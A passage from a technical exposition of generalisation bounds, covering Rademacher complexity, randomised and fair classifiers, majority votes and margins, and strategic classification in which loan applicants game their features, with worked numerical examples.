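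The value of $\gamma$ must be chosen before seeing the data, for the same reason as the class. In a proof about decision trees, Bartlett and Mendelson avoid this restriction by applying the bound for every whole number $K=1,2,3,\dots$, with a failure probability proportional to $1/K^2$. These probabilities have a finite sum, so one can scale them to add up to $\delta$. The user can then choose the best $K$ after seeing the data, which adds only about $2\ln K$ to the $\ln(1/\delta)$ under the square root.

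### Rules for building larger classes

Bartlett and Mendelson also list rules for finding the complexity of a class from the complexities of its parts. They state the rules with an absolute value, which makes some of them weaker. Hsu (2020), in *Rademacher process*, states several of them both with and without the absolute value. Both versions in the table have the factor $1/n$.

| Change to the class $F$ | Complexity without absolute value | Complexity with absolute value |
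|---|---|---|
| Remove functions | does not rise | does not rise |
| Multiply every function by $c$ | grows by the factor $\lvert c\rvert$ | grows by the factor $\lvert c\rvert$ |
| Add one fixed function $h$ to all | stays the same | rises by at most $\sup\lvert h\rvert/\sqrt n$ |
| Apply a function with Lipschitz constant $K$ | at most $K$ times as large | at most $2K$ times as large, if the function is 0 at 0 |
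| Form all sums $f_1+f_2$ from two classes | equals the sum of the two complexities | is at most the sum |
| Include all weighted averages of members | stays the same | stays the same |

Every row except the Lipschitz rule holds because the signed average $\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_if(z_i)$ is linear in $f$. For example, adding a fixed function $h$ to every $f$ adds a quantity that does not depend on $f$ and averages to zero over the random signs $\sigma_i$. If the complexity is defined with an absolute value, this quantity no longer averages to zero, so an extra term appears. The last row extends the bound to mixtures of classifiers.

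These rules can be combined to bound the complexity of a loss class. Suppose a model predicts a number, its loss is the squared error $(f(x)-y)^2$, and $f(x)-y$ always lies between −1 and 1. Subtracting the labels does not change the complexity, and squaring has Lipschitz constant 2 on this interval, so the loss class has at most twice the complexity of the class of predictions.

### Two cases at ten thousand examples

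With $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the sampling term is 0.012. The table gives the resulting limits on the gap for all credit-score cut-offs and for 1,000 classifiers fixed in advance.

| Class | Method | $2\mathfrak R_n$ or its bound | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cut-offs | complexity from the random walk | 0.016 | 0.028 |
| All cut-offs | Sauer's and Massart's lemmas | 0.043 | 0.055 |
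| 1,000 classifiers | Massart's lemma, losses not centred | 0.074 | 0.087 |
| 1,000 classifiers | Massart's lemma, centred losses | 0.037 | 0.049 |
| 1,000 classifiers | Hoeffding's inequality and union bound | not used | 0.022 |

For the cut-offs, Massart's lemma overstates the complexity by a factor of 2.7. It uses only the number and length of the loss vectors, not how similar they are. Neighbouring cut-offs differ on a single applicant, so they add hardly any new ways to match the coins. Even the theorem's limit of 0.028 is not tight. Rakhlin observes that, leaving the labels aside, the largest gap for cut-offs is the one-sided distance between a distribution function and its estimate from the sample, the quantity behind the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. By the classical limit law for that distance, its mean at this sample size is about 0.006, and in 95% of samples it stays below 0.012, which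 is a little under half the theorem's limit.

For the 1,000 classifiers, the older and simpler union bound gives less than half the theorem's margin. Part of the difference is the factor 2 from symmetrisation, which a finite class does not need. Each gap $L(f)-\hat L_n(f)$ is already an average of independent terms with mean zero, so the argument behind Massart's lemma applies to the gaps directly. It bounds the expected largest gap by $\sqrt{\ln N/(2n)}=0.019$, compared with 0.037 using random signs. The rest of the difference arises because the theorem bounds the mean of the largest gap and then adds a separate allowance for chance, giving a sum of two square roots. The union bound puts $\ln N$ and $\ln(1/\delta)$ under one root, and $\sqrt{a+b}$ is smaller than $\sqrt a+\sqrt b$. Removing the factor 2 would reduce the margin to 0.031, and using a single root reduces it further to 0.022.

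The Rademacher bound becomes tighter than the union bound when a class is large and its members are similar. For a finite set of cut-offs, the union bound is better up to about 360,000 of them. Beyond that, the union bound keeps growing, while the Rademacher bound is 0.028 for all cut-offs at once. Similarity can also make the Rademacher bound tighter with only 1,000 classifiers. Suppose that, whatever the sample, each disagrees with one particular member of the class on at most 1% of the examples. Subtracting that member's losses from every member's doesn't change the complexity, and the resulting vectors have at most 100 non-zero entries. Their length is therefore at most 10, compared with 50 from centring alone. Massart's lemma then gives a limit on the gap of 0.020, compared with 0.022 from the union bound, which doesn't depend on how similar the classifiers are.

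## Why a mixture of classifiers has the same complexity as its components

A lender with a thousand rules does not have to settle on one of them. It can put 70% of the weight on one rule and 30% on another, and draw a rule afresh for each applicant. Such a mixture, also known as a randomised classifier or Gibbs classifier, is a probability distribution $Q$ over classifiers. Its loss on an example is the expected loss of the classifier drawn:

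$$f_Q(z)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}\,f(z).$$

If only the first rule is wrong about an applicant, the mixture's loss on that applicant is 0.7. The mixture's risk $L(Q)$ and empirical risk $\hat L_n(Q)$ are those of the function $f_Q$.

The set of all mixtures of a group of classifiers has exactly the same Rademacher complexity as the original classifiers. A bound that depends on the number of mixtures would be useless, because even two classifiers have infinitely many, one for each way of splitting the weight between them. The VC dimension does not apply directly either, because a mixture's loss can fall between 0 and 1.

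### The equality, proved both ways

Let $\tilde F$ be the class of all functions $f_Q$. Fix a sample and a pattern of signs. For any mixture,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f_Q(z_i)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(z_i)\Big]\le\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(z_i),$$

because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest of the values it averages. So no mixture matches the signs better than the best single classifier. Conversely, every classifier is itself a mixture, with all its weight on one point, so the best mixture matches the signs at least as well as the best classifier. The two suprema are therefore equal for every sample and every sign pattern, and averaging gives

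$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(\tilde F)=\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(F),\qquad \mathfrak R_n(\tilde F)=\mathfrak R_n(F).$$

If the lender draws the credit-score cut-off at random, an applicant's probability of approval never falls as the score rises. Any approval curve with this property, smooth or stepped, comes from some distribution over cut-offs. On the three applicants from the earlier example, mixing turns the four loss patterns 000, 001, 011 and 111 into all triples $a\le b\le c$ of numbers between 0 and 1. The largest signed sum over these triples still occurs at one of the four original patterns, so the complexity is still 1/3. At ten thousand applicants, the limit of 0.028 on the gap holds for every approval curve that never falls as the score rises.

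Bartlett and Mendelson state the equality as a rule about convex hulls. The convex hull of a class is the set of all weighted averages of its members. Their version also lets the averages include the negatives $-f$ without raising the complexity, but only because their definition of complexity takes an absolute value. Without it, adding negatives can raise the complexity. For a single classifier that is wrong on all three applicants, the complexity rises from 0 to 1/2.

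The same equality appears in work on people who change their features to get a better decision. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) proved it as a lemma in its first version, from February 2025. Each person's features pass through a response function $\Delta$ before reaching the classifier, and the lemma requires $\Delta$ to be fixed. The proof is the two-way argument above with $\Delta(x_i)$ in place of $x_i$. A fixed response changes the distribution of the data, but the examples $(\Delta(x_i),y_i)$ are still independent draws from one distribution, so everything proved for ordinary data holds for them.

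### The gap of a mixture is an average of gaps

A more elementary argument reaches the same guarantee without random signs. Both the risk and the empirical risk of a mixture are averages over its components, so

$$L(Q)-\hat L_n(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}\big[L(f)-\hat L_n(f)\big]\le\sup_{f\in F}\big(L(f)-\hat L_n(f)\big).$$

Any uniform bound on the components' gaps, whatever its proof, is therefore also a uniform bound on the mixtures' gaps. For the 1,000 classifiers fixed in advance, with 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the union bound limited every gap to 0.022. The same limit holds for all their mixtures, with the same failure probability. The lender may choose any weights, even after looking at the data. If it puts 60% of the weight on a rule that errs on 5% of the training examples and 40% on one that errs on 8%, the mixture's empirical risk is 6.2% and its risk is at most 8.4%.

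If the lender chose the weights beforehand, $f_Q$ is a single fixed function with values between 0 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality is enough. Otherwise, the bound has to hold for all the components at once.

### Fair classification as a reason to mix

Mixing alone does not lower the error rate. A mixture's risk is an average of its components' risks, and an average is never below its smallest term, so some component has a risk at least as low as the mixture's. The same is true of empirical risk, though possibly for a different component. Mixtures become useful when the classifier must also satisfy a constraint.

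Suppose a lender has three rules. Rule A errs on 10% of applicants and approves men 20 percentage points more often than women. Rule B also errs on 10%, but approves women 20 points more often than men. Rule C errs on 16% and approves men and women at the same rate. If the lender must have equal approval rates, C is the only single rule it can use. An even mixture of A and B also has equal approval rates, and it errs on only 10%.

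Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turned this into a general training method. Their examples carry a protected attribute, such as race or sex, along with the features and the label. They concentrate on two definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires the classifier to approve every group at the overall rate, and equalised odds requires the same separately among people with the same true label. Both are linear constraints on conditional averages

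$$\mu_j(h)=\mathbb{E}\big[g_j(X,A,Y,h(X))\mid\mathcal E_j\big],$$

where $h$ is a classifier, $g_j$ takes values between 0 and 1, and $\mathcal E_j$ is an event such as "the applicant is a woman" that does not depend on $h$. For a mixture, $\mu_j(Q)$ is the average of $\mu_j(h)$ over $Q$, just as with the risk.

Let $\hat\gamma_k(Q)\le\hat c_k$ be the constraints as measured on the training data. The method attaches a price $\lambda_k\ge0$ to each constraint, with the total of the prices capped at $B$, and looks at

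$$\Lambda(Q,\lambda)=\hat L_n(Q)+\sum_k\lambda_k\big(\hat\gamma_k(Q)-\hat c_k\big).$$

$\Lambda$ is the pay-off in a game in which one player picks the mixture $Q$ to make $\Lambda$ small and the other picks the multipliers $\lambda$ to make it large. Because $\Lambda$ is linear in both $Q$ and $\lambda$, the game has an equilibrium, whose mixture is the most accurate one that satisfies the constraints, up to an error that shrinks as $B$ grows.

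The algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium in rounds. In each round it sets the Lagrange multipliers, raising those on constraints that the classifiers so far have violated, and then trains the classifier that minimises $\Lambda$ at these multipliers. A single classifier is enough for this step, again because $\Lambda$ is linear in $Q$, and finding it is an ordinary classification problem in which different mistakes have different penalties. Under demographic parity, for instance, the multipliers add a penalty to every approval in a group whose approval rate is too high. The next classifier may then approve too few people in that group, which moves the multipliers the other way. No single round has to produce a fair classifier, but the average over the rounds approaches the equilibrium, so the algorithm returns a mixture with equal weight on the classifier from each round.

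Rademacher complexity enters when Agarwal and colleagues pass from the training data to new people. Let $H$ be the class of classifiers. They show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h\in H$ has a risk within

$$2R_n(H)+\frac{2}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its empirical risk, and extend this to every mixture by averaging. They need the extension because the mixture depends on the data through every round of training. Its complexity is nevertheless that of $H$, so a mixture from a million rounds has the same bound as a single classifier. Their $R_n$ is the largest complexity over all possible samples, with the factor $1/n$ and an absolute value. The term $2/\sqrt n$ is a by-product of the absolute value and disappears without it.

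The conditional averages obey the same bound, but with $n_j$, the number of training examples in the event $\mathcal E_j$, in place of $n$, so the guarantees are weaker for small groups. For a lender who mixes credit-score cut-offs, the version without the absolute value gives a 95% probability that the approval rate among all 10,000 applicants is within 2.9 percentage points of the rate on new applicants. For a group of 1,000, the margin is 9.2 points.

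To state the final guarantee, let $Q^*$ be the most accurate mixture that truly satisfies the constraints $\gamma_k(Q)\le c_k$. Chance could make $Q^*$ look slightly unfair on the sample, so the method loosens each constraint by an allowance $\varepsilon_k$ at least as large as the possible sampling error. Let $\nu$ be the most that either player could still gain when the algorithm stops. With high probability, the mixture $\hat Q$ it returns satisfies

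$$L(\hat Q)\le L(Q^*)+2\nu+4R_n(H)+\frac4{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}n},\qquad \gamma_k(\hat Q)\le c_k+\frac{1+2\nu}B+2\varepsilon_k.$$

The 4 in front of $R_n(H)$ comes from applying the uniform bound to both $\hat Q$ and $Q^*$. As in empirical risk minimisation, Hoeffding's inequality is enough for $Q^*$, and using it there would reduce the 4 to a 2.

The guarantee on running time is much weaker. For demographic parity with two groups, $B=10$ and $\nu=0.01$, the bound is about 26 million rounds of training, and even then the constraint may be violated by ten percentage points before any sampling error. The algorithm computes $\nu$ after every round and stops once it is small enough, so a real run can be far shorter.

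Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four data sets of 7,918 to 60,420 people, about income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations, and kept a quarter of each for testing. On the test data it generally matched or beat three earlier methods, with either logistic regression or boosted decision trees as the underlying classifier. They also tried a simpler variant that trains one classifier for each point on a grid of Lagrange multipliers and returns the best. Its test results were very close to the mixture's, so in these data sets mixing gained little over a well-chosen single classifier. The grid becomes impractical with more groups, though, because it needs more dimensions. With four groups it needs three for demographic parity and six for equalised odds.

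### Later work on mixtures under constraints

*Fair Regression* (2019) extends the approach to models that predict a number, with a fairness constraint at every threshold on the prediction. Its bound includes the complexity of the classifiers that these thresholds create, which can be higher than the complexity of the predictors.

More recent methods often randomise a trained model's output without changing the model. In *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025) start from the estimated probability of each label and choose, for each feature vector, a distribution over the possible predictions. Their constraints include fairness, limits on how often a classifier may abstain, and limits on churn, the share of decisions that differ from those of an earlier classifier. All of these are linear in the randomised classifier, so the best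 such classifier solves a linear programme. They show that it randomises only between predictions that tie for the lowest sum of expected loss and weighted constraint terms, so most people may get a definite answer. The guarantee depends on how accurately the losses and constraints are estimated, and includes an extra term for the adjustment itself.

Randomising can also achieve what no single classifier can. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) sets a separate limit on the error rate for each of two classes. A deterministic method needs some slack in these limits. Without it, for some distributions, every pair of classifiers that meets the limits abstains far more than necessary, even if the distribution is fully known. A randomised method, which adds a biased coin flip for each class, meets the limits exactly. *Individual Fairness In Strategic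 Classification* (2026) uses random cut-offs to give people with similar scores similar chances of approval, whereas a single fixed cut-off would approve everyone on one side of it and reject everyone on the other, however close their scores. A linear programme finds the most accurate distribution of cut-offs.

### Drawing one classifier and keeping it

The bound for a mixture applies to its expected loss, with a new rule drawn for each prediction. A lender who draws one rule and keeps it can have a much higher risk. With 90% of the weight on a rule with risk 2% and 10% on a rule with risk 50%, the mixture's risk is 6.8%, but the lender has a one in ten chance of keeping the rule with risk 50%. Markov's inequality guarantees only that the chance of drawing a rule with at least twice the average risk is at most 1/2.

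The uniform bound still applies to the rule drawn, since it belongs to the class. The lender can compute the rule's empirical risk, add the margin, and discard the rule if the total is too high. In a problem with constraints, however, there may be no good rule to draw. Rules A and B above are fair only in combination, and whichever one the lender keeps will favour one sex by 20 points.

*Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives an extreme case for a classifier that has to work well on $k$ populations. Each population consists of one kind of person, and the $i$-th of $k$ classifiers is wrong only about the $i$-th kind. The even mixture of these classifiers has risk $1/k$ on every population, but each single classifier is wrong about everyone in one population.

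Larsen and colleagues also prove that turning a mixture into a single classifier can be computationally hard. Their example has many overlapping groups of people, and each group gives two populations, one in which everyone has label +1 and one in which the same people all have label −1. A fair coin has risk 1/2 on all these populations. A fixed classifier can match that only if it predicts +1 for exactly half of every group, and finding such a classifier, or even coming close, is NP-hard in general. The difficulty disappears if people with the same features have the same distribution of labels in every population. One can then draw a classifier from the mixture separately for each feature vector and fix its prediction there. The risk becomes a sum of many independent contributions, which stays near its mean unless a few feature vectors are very common, and the algorithm of Larsen and colleagues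 uses extra samples to handle those. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) also replaces a randomised classifier with a fixed one without weakening its error guarantee, for normally distributed features and a few other distributions. For binary features, it makes the choices separately in each cell of a partition of the feature space.

### Majority votes

A majority vote gives each person the label that carries the most weight under $Q$. It uses the same weights as the mixture but involves no chance, and its risk can be higher or lower. Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, consider $M \geq 3$ equally weighted classifiers that are each wrong about $1/M$ of people, with no two wrong about the same person. The vote is then always right, while the mixture has risk $1/M$. The vote does worse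 than the mixture if classifiers with 51% of the weight are wrong about the same tenth of people and there are no other errors. The mixture's risk is then 5.1% and the vote's is 10%.

It cannot get much worse than that. When the vote is wrong about an example, at least half the weight is on classifiers that are wrong, so $f_Q(z)\ge1/2$. The vote's loss is therefore never more than $2f_Q(z)$, and

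$$L(\text{vote})\le2L(Q).$$

Doubling any bound for mixtures therefore gives a bound for votes. Masegosa and colleagues note that votes usually do better than the mixture, because the errors of different classifiers partly cancel. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) likewise notes that one cannot tell from the mixture's risk alone whether errors cancel. In the random forests that Masegosa and colleagues tested, choosing weights to minimise the doubled bound typically made the vote worse on new data, because it concentrated the weight on a few of the best trees. PAC-Bayesian analyses bound the risk of mixtures kept near a prior. According to *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026), most such analyses of votes still rely on indirect relations like this doubling and do not bound the vote's own gap.

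A class of majority votes can have higher complexity than the classifiers that vote. The class of all cut-off rules and their reversals, which approve everyone below the cut-off, has at most twice the complexity of the cut-offs alone, or about 0.016 at ten thousand applicants, and its mixtures have the same complexity. Suppose one rule in this class approves only the highest-scoring of three applicants, another approves only the lowest, and a third approves all three. Their majority vote approves the highest and the lowest and rejects the one in the middle, which no single rule in the class can do. With more rules, votes can produce any labelling of any number of different scores, so the class of votes has complexity 1/2 and the standard bound for it is vacuous.

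The margin bound avoids this problem. With labels of ±1, the vote is the sign of the score $\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\,h(x)$, and its margin on an example is the total weight of the classifiers that are right minus the total weight of those that are wrong. The scores are weighted averages of classifiers in the original class $G$, so by the convex-hull rule the class of scores has the same complexity as $G$. For a margin $\gamma$ fixed in advance, the bound therefore limits the risk of every vote to the share of training examples with a margin below $\gamma$, plus $2\mathfrak R_n(G)/\gamma$ and the usual sampling term.

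Suppose that, with the 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 examples, the classifiers that are wrong on each training example hold a quarter of the weight. The mixture's empirical risk is then 25%, and doubling the bound on its risk gives a bound of 54% on the vote's risk, which is higher than the risk of a coin flip. But the margin is 0.5 on every example, so the margin bound with $\gamma=0.5$ limits the vote's risk to 16%.

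Margins became important through boosting, which trains classifiers one after another to correct the errors of the vote so far. Schapire and colleagues found in 1998 that boosted votes sometimes keep improving on new data after they stop making errors on the training data (recounted in Larsen and Schalburg, 2025, *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*). The margins were still growing, and Schapire and colleagues proved the first margin bound for votes to explain the improvement. Their proof returns to the mixture by drawing $m$ classifiers from $Q$ and letting them vote with equal weight. If $m$ is large enough compared with $1/\gamma^2$, the small vote nearly always agrees with the full vote where the margin is at least $\gamma$, and there are few enough small votes for a union bound.

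For $N$ classifiers their bound adds a term of order $\sqrt{\ln n\,\ln N/(\gamma^2n)}$ to the share of small margins. The bound through Rademacher complexity has no factor $\ln n$. Larsen and Schalburg prove a bound that is better still when few margins are small. If none is below $\gamma$, the added term is of order

$$\frac{\ln N}{\gamma^2n}\,\ln\frac{\gamma^2n}{\ln N},$$

apart from the allowance for chance, so it shrinks almost like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. The bound matches a known lower bound up to a constant, except for extremely large samples. Since the constant is unspecified, it gives no percentage to set beside the 16%. *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025) sharpens the earlier bounds for votes too, and derives from them a learning method with the best possible expected error, which takes the majority of just three large-margin classifiers.

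### Measures that are not linear in Q

Results pass from components to mixtures because the risk is linear in $Q$. Masegosa and colleagues improve the factor-of-two relation with the tandem loss, which is the probability that two classifiers drawn independently from $Q$ are both wrong about the same example. It equals $\mathbb{E}\,f_Q(z)^2$, which is quadratic in $Q$, and the vote's risk is at most four times the tandem loss. A bound on the gaps of single classifiers doesn't bound the tandem loss's gap, but a uniform bound for all pairs does, because the tandem loss is an average over pairs of classifiers. The 1,000 classifiers form about 500,000 pairs, and the union bound over these bounds the gap by 0.028, not much more than the 0.022 for single classifiers. When a quarter of the weight is wrong on every training example, the empirical tandem loss is 1/16, and the vote's risk is at most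 $4\times(0.0625+0.028)$, or about 36%. This is lower than the 54% from the factor-of-two relation but higher than the 16% from margins.

A mixture can have a larger generalisation gap than any of its components when the measure is a ratio whose denominator depends on the classifier. Predictive parity, another definition of fairness, uses such a ratio, because it compares the share of approved applicants who repay in different groups. Agarwal and colleagues exclude it, along with calibration, because the event it conditions on, approval, depends on the classifier. Suppose that 90% of the applicants approved by one rule repay, and 50% of those approved by a second, both in the sample and among new applicants. The first rule approves 10% of applicants in the sample and 20% of new applicants, while the second approves 90% of both. For an even mixture of the two rules, the share of approved applicants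 who repay is 54% in the sample and 57% among new applicants, so the mixture has a gap of three percentage points although neither rule has one.

The risk is no longer linear in the weights when people choose their features after seeing $Q$, because changing the weights then changes the loss of every component.

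## Proved bounds when the people being classified respond

A lender who approves everyone with a credit score of at least 650 gives an applicant at 630 a reason to raise the score by 20 points. The applicant might open a new card or move a debt for the month of the application, which doesn't change the chance of repayment. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game with two moves. The learner publishes a classifier $h$, and each person then weighs the gain from a better decision against the cost $c(x,x')$ of changing their features from $x$ to $x'$. An applicant whom $h$ would already approve changes nothing, and a rejected applicant moves to an approved $x'$ only if the cost is less than the gain. The label never changes. The paper gives the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their parents' home, which parents can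 raise by buying an attic full of books that nobody reads.

Let $\Delta_h(x)$ be the features that a person with original features $x$ presents to $h$. This map is the response function. The strategic risk of $h$ and its empirical version are

$$L_{\mathrm{str}}(h)=P\big(h(\Delta_h(x))\ne y\big),\qquad \hat L_{\mathrm{str}}(h)=\frac1n\,\#\{i:\,h(\Delta_h(x_i))\ne y_i\}.$$

The training examples hold original features, and the learner computes how each person would respond to each classifier. Strategic empirical risk minimisation picks the classifier with the lowest $\hat L_{\mathrm{str}}$. Whether the bounds for ordinary data also apply here depends on whether the response function changes with the classifier.

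### Fixed responses

Suppose all applicants follow the same advice column before they apply, whatever rule the lender uses. Then the response function $\Delta$ is the same for all classifiers, and the presented features are ordinary data from another distribution, as in Geary and Gouk's lemma, so the standard theorem and the VC dimension bound apply unchanged.

The complexity may change, since it depends on the distribution. If the cut-off was 650 for years and everyone between 620 and 650 therefore presents a score of 650, many applicants become indistinguishable. Ties can only lower the complexity of the cut-offs, so the limit of 0.028 on the gap at ten thousand applicants still holds. The lender needs training data with the presented features, or enough knowledge of $\Delta$ to compute them, because a bound computed on the original features does not apply to a population that presents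 different ones.

### Responses that depend on the classifier

If the response changes with $h$, the theorem still applies, but to the strategic loss class $F_{\mathrm{str}}$. For each classifier $h$, this class contains the function that maps an original example $(x,y)$ to 1 if $h(\Delta_h(x))\ne y$ and to 0 otherwise. These functions take values in $[0,1]$ and the class is fixed before sampling, so the standard bound, with $\mathfrak R_n(F_{\mathrm{str}})$ as the complexity, limits $L_{\mathrm{str}}(h)-\hat L_{\mathrm{str}}(h)$ for every $h$ at once.

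Each person's response must depend only on the classifier and that person's own features. If applicants compete for a limited number of loans and watch one another, the losses on different examples are no longer independent.

The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_n(F_{\mathrm{str}})$ need not be close to that of the ordinary loss class, because the ordinary class evaluates every classifier on the same $n$ points, while $F_{\mathrm{str}}$ evaluates each classifier on the points people present in response to it.

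Credit-score cut-offs have the same complexity whether or not applicants respond to them. Suppose approval is worth the effort of raising a score by up to 30 points. A cut-off at 680 then approves everyone whose original score is at least 650, and in general a cut-off at $t$ acts like an ordinary cut-off at $t-30$. The strategic class is therefore still the class of cut-offs. Applicants can also differ in how much they can raise their scores. A cut-off then sorts them by the highest score each can reach, which is still a single number per person.

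### Separable costs

Hardt and colleagues prove that many problems with several features reduce to this one. They call a cost separable if it has the form

$$c(x,x')=\max\{0,\;c_2(x')-c_1(x)\},$$

where every value of $c_1$ is also a value of $c_2$, so that everybody has some option that costs nothing. The simplest case is a cost in money. If each set of features has a price, moving up costs the difference in price and moving down is free. For parents with 50 books who want 100, the cost is the price of 50 books.

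For any classifier, let $s$ be the lowest value of $c_2$ among the features it approves, and let $u$ be the gain from approval. A person can reach approval at a cost below $u$ exactly when $c_1(x)>s-u$. Once people respond, every classifier, however complicated, therefore acts as a cut-off on the single number $c_1(x)$.

The class of all classifiers has complexity 1/2 when no two people have the same features, which makes the ordinary bound vacuous. Its strategic loss class has at most the complexity of the cut-offs, about 0.008 with ten thousand people, so a response can also make a class simpler. The learner loses accuracy, however, because no classifier can use any information about a person beyond $c_1(x)$. If gaming is easy for everyone, the best strategic risk may be no better than that of a coin flip, though the lender will still estimate it precisely.

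The bound that Hardt and colleagues state covers a more ambitious task. They want one sample to serve for many labels, as when a school uses the same records to predict who will graduate and later who will make a good athlete. Let $H$ be a class of labelling rules with values $\pm1$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every rule in $H$ and every cut-off at once, the empirical strategic risk is within

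$$4\,\mathfrak R_n(H)+8\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n+1)}n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}n}$$

of the strategic risk. The proof writes the loss in terms of the product of a label $a$ and a decision $b$, both $\pm1$, and uses the identity $ab=|a+b|-1$. The absolute value has Lipschitz constant 1, so the contraction rule bounds the complexity of the products by those of $H$ and of the cut-offs. Hardt and colleagues allow an extra factor of 2 at this step, which the contraction rule without absolute values makes unnecessary. The middle term comes from a union bound over the $n+1$ labellings that cut-offs can produce.

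For a single labelling rule, $\mathfrak R_n(H)=0$, and the margin is 0.27 at $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$. Using the exact complexity of the cut-offs gives a margin of 0.030 for deviations in either direction. The ninefold difference comes from loose constants, so the 0.27 margin is not evidence that gaming makes the estimate unreliable.

Strategic empirical risk minimisation is also easy here, because only $n+1$ cut-offs need to be tried. If the cost is the minimum of $k$ separable costs, as when people can choose between $k$ ways of improving their file, $\ln(n+1)$ in the bound becomes $k\ln(n+1)$ and the running time grows like $n^k$. Every cost function on a finite set of features is such a minimum, but $k$ may have to be very large. Hardt and colleagues show that for general costs it is NP-hard even to approximate the best strategic classifier closely.

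### Linear classifiers

Distances are the most common costs in this literature, and they are not separable. Suppose that changing $x$ to $x'$ costs more the larger $\|x'-x\|$ is, and that approval is worth a move of length at most $u_*$. A linear classifier approves when $\langle w,x\rangle+b\ge0$. How much can an applicant add to the score? Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, give the answer as $u_*\|w\|_*$, where the dual norm $\|w\|_*$ is the largest increase in the score that a move of length 1 can bring. If the distance is Euclidean, $\|w\|_*$ is just the length of $w$. Applicants therefore get approval when

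$$\langle w,x\rangle+b+u_*\|w\|_*\ge0.$$

The strategic classifier here is a linear classifier on the original features with a higher intercept. The strategic class is therefore contained in the class of linear classifiers, so for $d$ features its VC dimension is at most $d+1$, the same bound as without gaming.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conclude that a lender who knows $u_*$ and the norm can find the best classifier for people who do not respond, lower its intercept by $u_*\|w\|_*$ and publish the result. Every applicant then gets the same decision as before, so in principle gaming does not reduce the lender's accuracy. However, some honest applicants now have to pay for changes to get the approval they would have had anyway.

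In *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2021) give each person a number $r$, the value to that person of a positive decision, which is negative for those who would rather avoid one. Their example is workers without paid leave, some of whom preferred not to be tested under the early rules for COVID-19 testing. The strategic VC dimension $d_{\mathrm{str}}$ is the largest number of people, each with features and a value $r$, to whom the classifiers can give every pattern of decisions after those people respond. Sundaram and colleagues prove that strategic empirical risk minimisation comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best strategic risk with on the order of $(d_{\mathrm{str}}+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ examples. They treat $r$ as one more feature and apply the usual Rademacher argument. If costs are separable and nobody is indifferent, $d_{\mathrm{str}}$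 is at most 2 for any class of classifiers.

For linear classifiers and a cost $\|x'-x\|$, the condition for approval becomes $\langle w,x\rangle+b+r\|w\|_*\ge0$. Dividing by $\|w\|_*$ rescales $w$ to dual norm 1, so the decision is the sign of $\langle w,x\rangle+b+r$. The functions $\langle w,x\rangle+b$ form a vector space of dimension $d+1$, and adding the same function $r$ to all of them doesn't let their signs shatter more than $d+1$ points. Sundaram and colleagues show that the strategic VC dimension is exactly $d+1$, and that it drops by one for each independent direction in which people can move at zero cost.

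The theorem requires the same norm for everybody. People may differ in how much they will change their features, but not in which features they find easier to change. Sundaram and colleagues show that without this condition, the strategic VC dimension can be infinite even with only two features. Their abstract describes the result more broadly, as if the strategic VC dimension of linear classifiers never exceeded the ordinary one.

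Sundaram and colleagues prove that finding the best linear classifier is NP-hard if people's preferences are arbitrary, even when that classifier makes no errors after people respond. Finding such an error-free classifier takes polynomial time if the same norm applies to everybody and everyone who deserves rejection values approval at least as much as anyone who deserves approval. The second condition holds, for example, when all applicants value a loan equally.

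### The strategic hinge loss and its correction

In practice, people train linear classifiers with a loss that is easier to minimise than the number of errors, such as the hinge loss $\max\{0,1-y\,s\}$, where $s$ is the score and $y=\pm1$ the label. This loss can't be adapted simply by computing the score from the presented features, because applicants change their features no more than they need to. Everyone who moves lands exactly on the boundary, with a score of 0, so their hinge loss is 1 whether they reached the boundary easily or barely.

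Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, keep the original features and shift the score instead. Their strategic hinge loss, in the form that Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld later gave it for general norms, is

$$\max\big\{0,\;1-y\,(\langle w,x\rangle+u_*\|w\|_*)\big\}.$$

The strategic hinge loss is never below the strategic 0–1 loss. In tests on synthetic data, averaged over 30 random splits, both the strategic hinge and the obvious adaptation came close to the best accuracy in the easier settings, but the strategic hinge needed fewer examples. In a harder setting the obvious adaptation did not come close to that accuracy, and its training accuracy showed that the failure was in optimisation, not generalisation.

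To bound the gap, leave the intercept aside and suppose that $w$ has Euclidean length at most $B$, that its dual norm is also at most $B$, and that no feature vector is longer than $X$. The shifted scores $\langle w,x\rangle+u_*\|w\|_*$ have an empirical Rademacher complexity of at most

$$\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_w\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\langle w,x_i\rangle\;+\;\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_w\,u_*\|w\|_*\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i.$$

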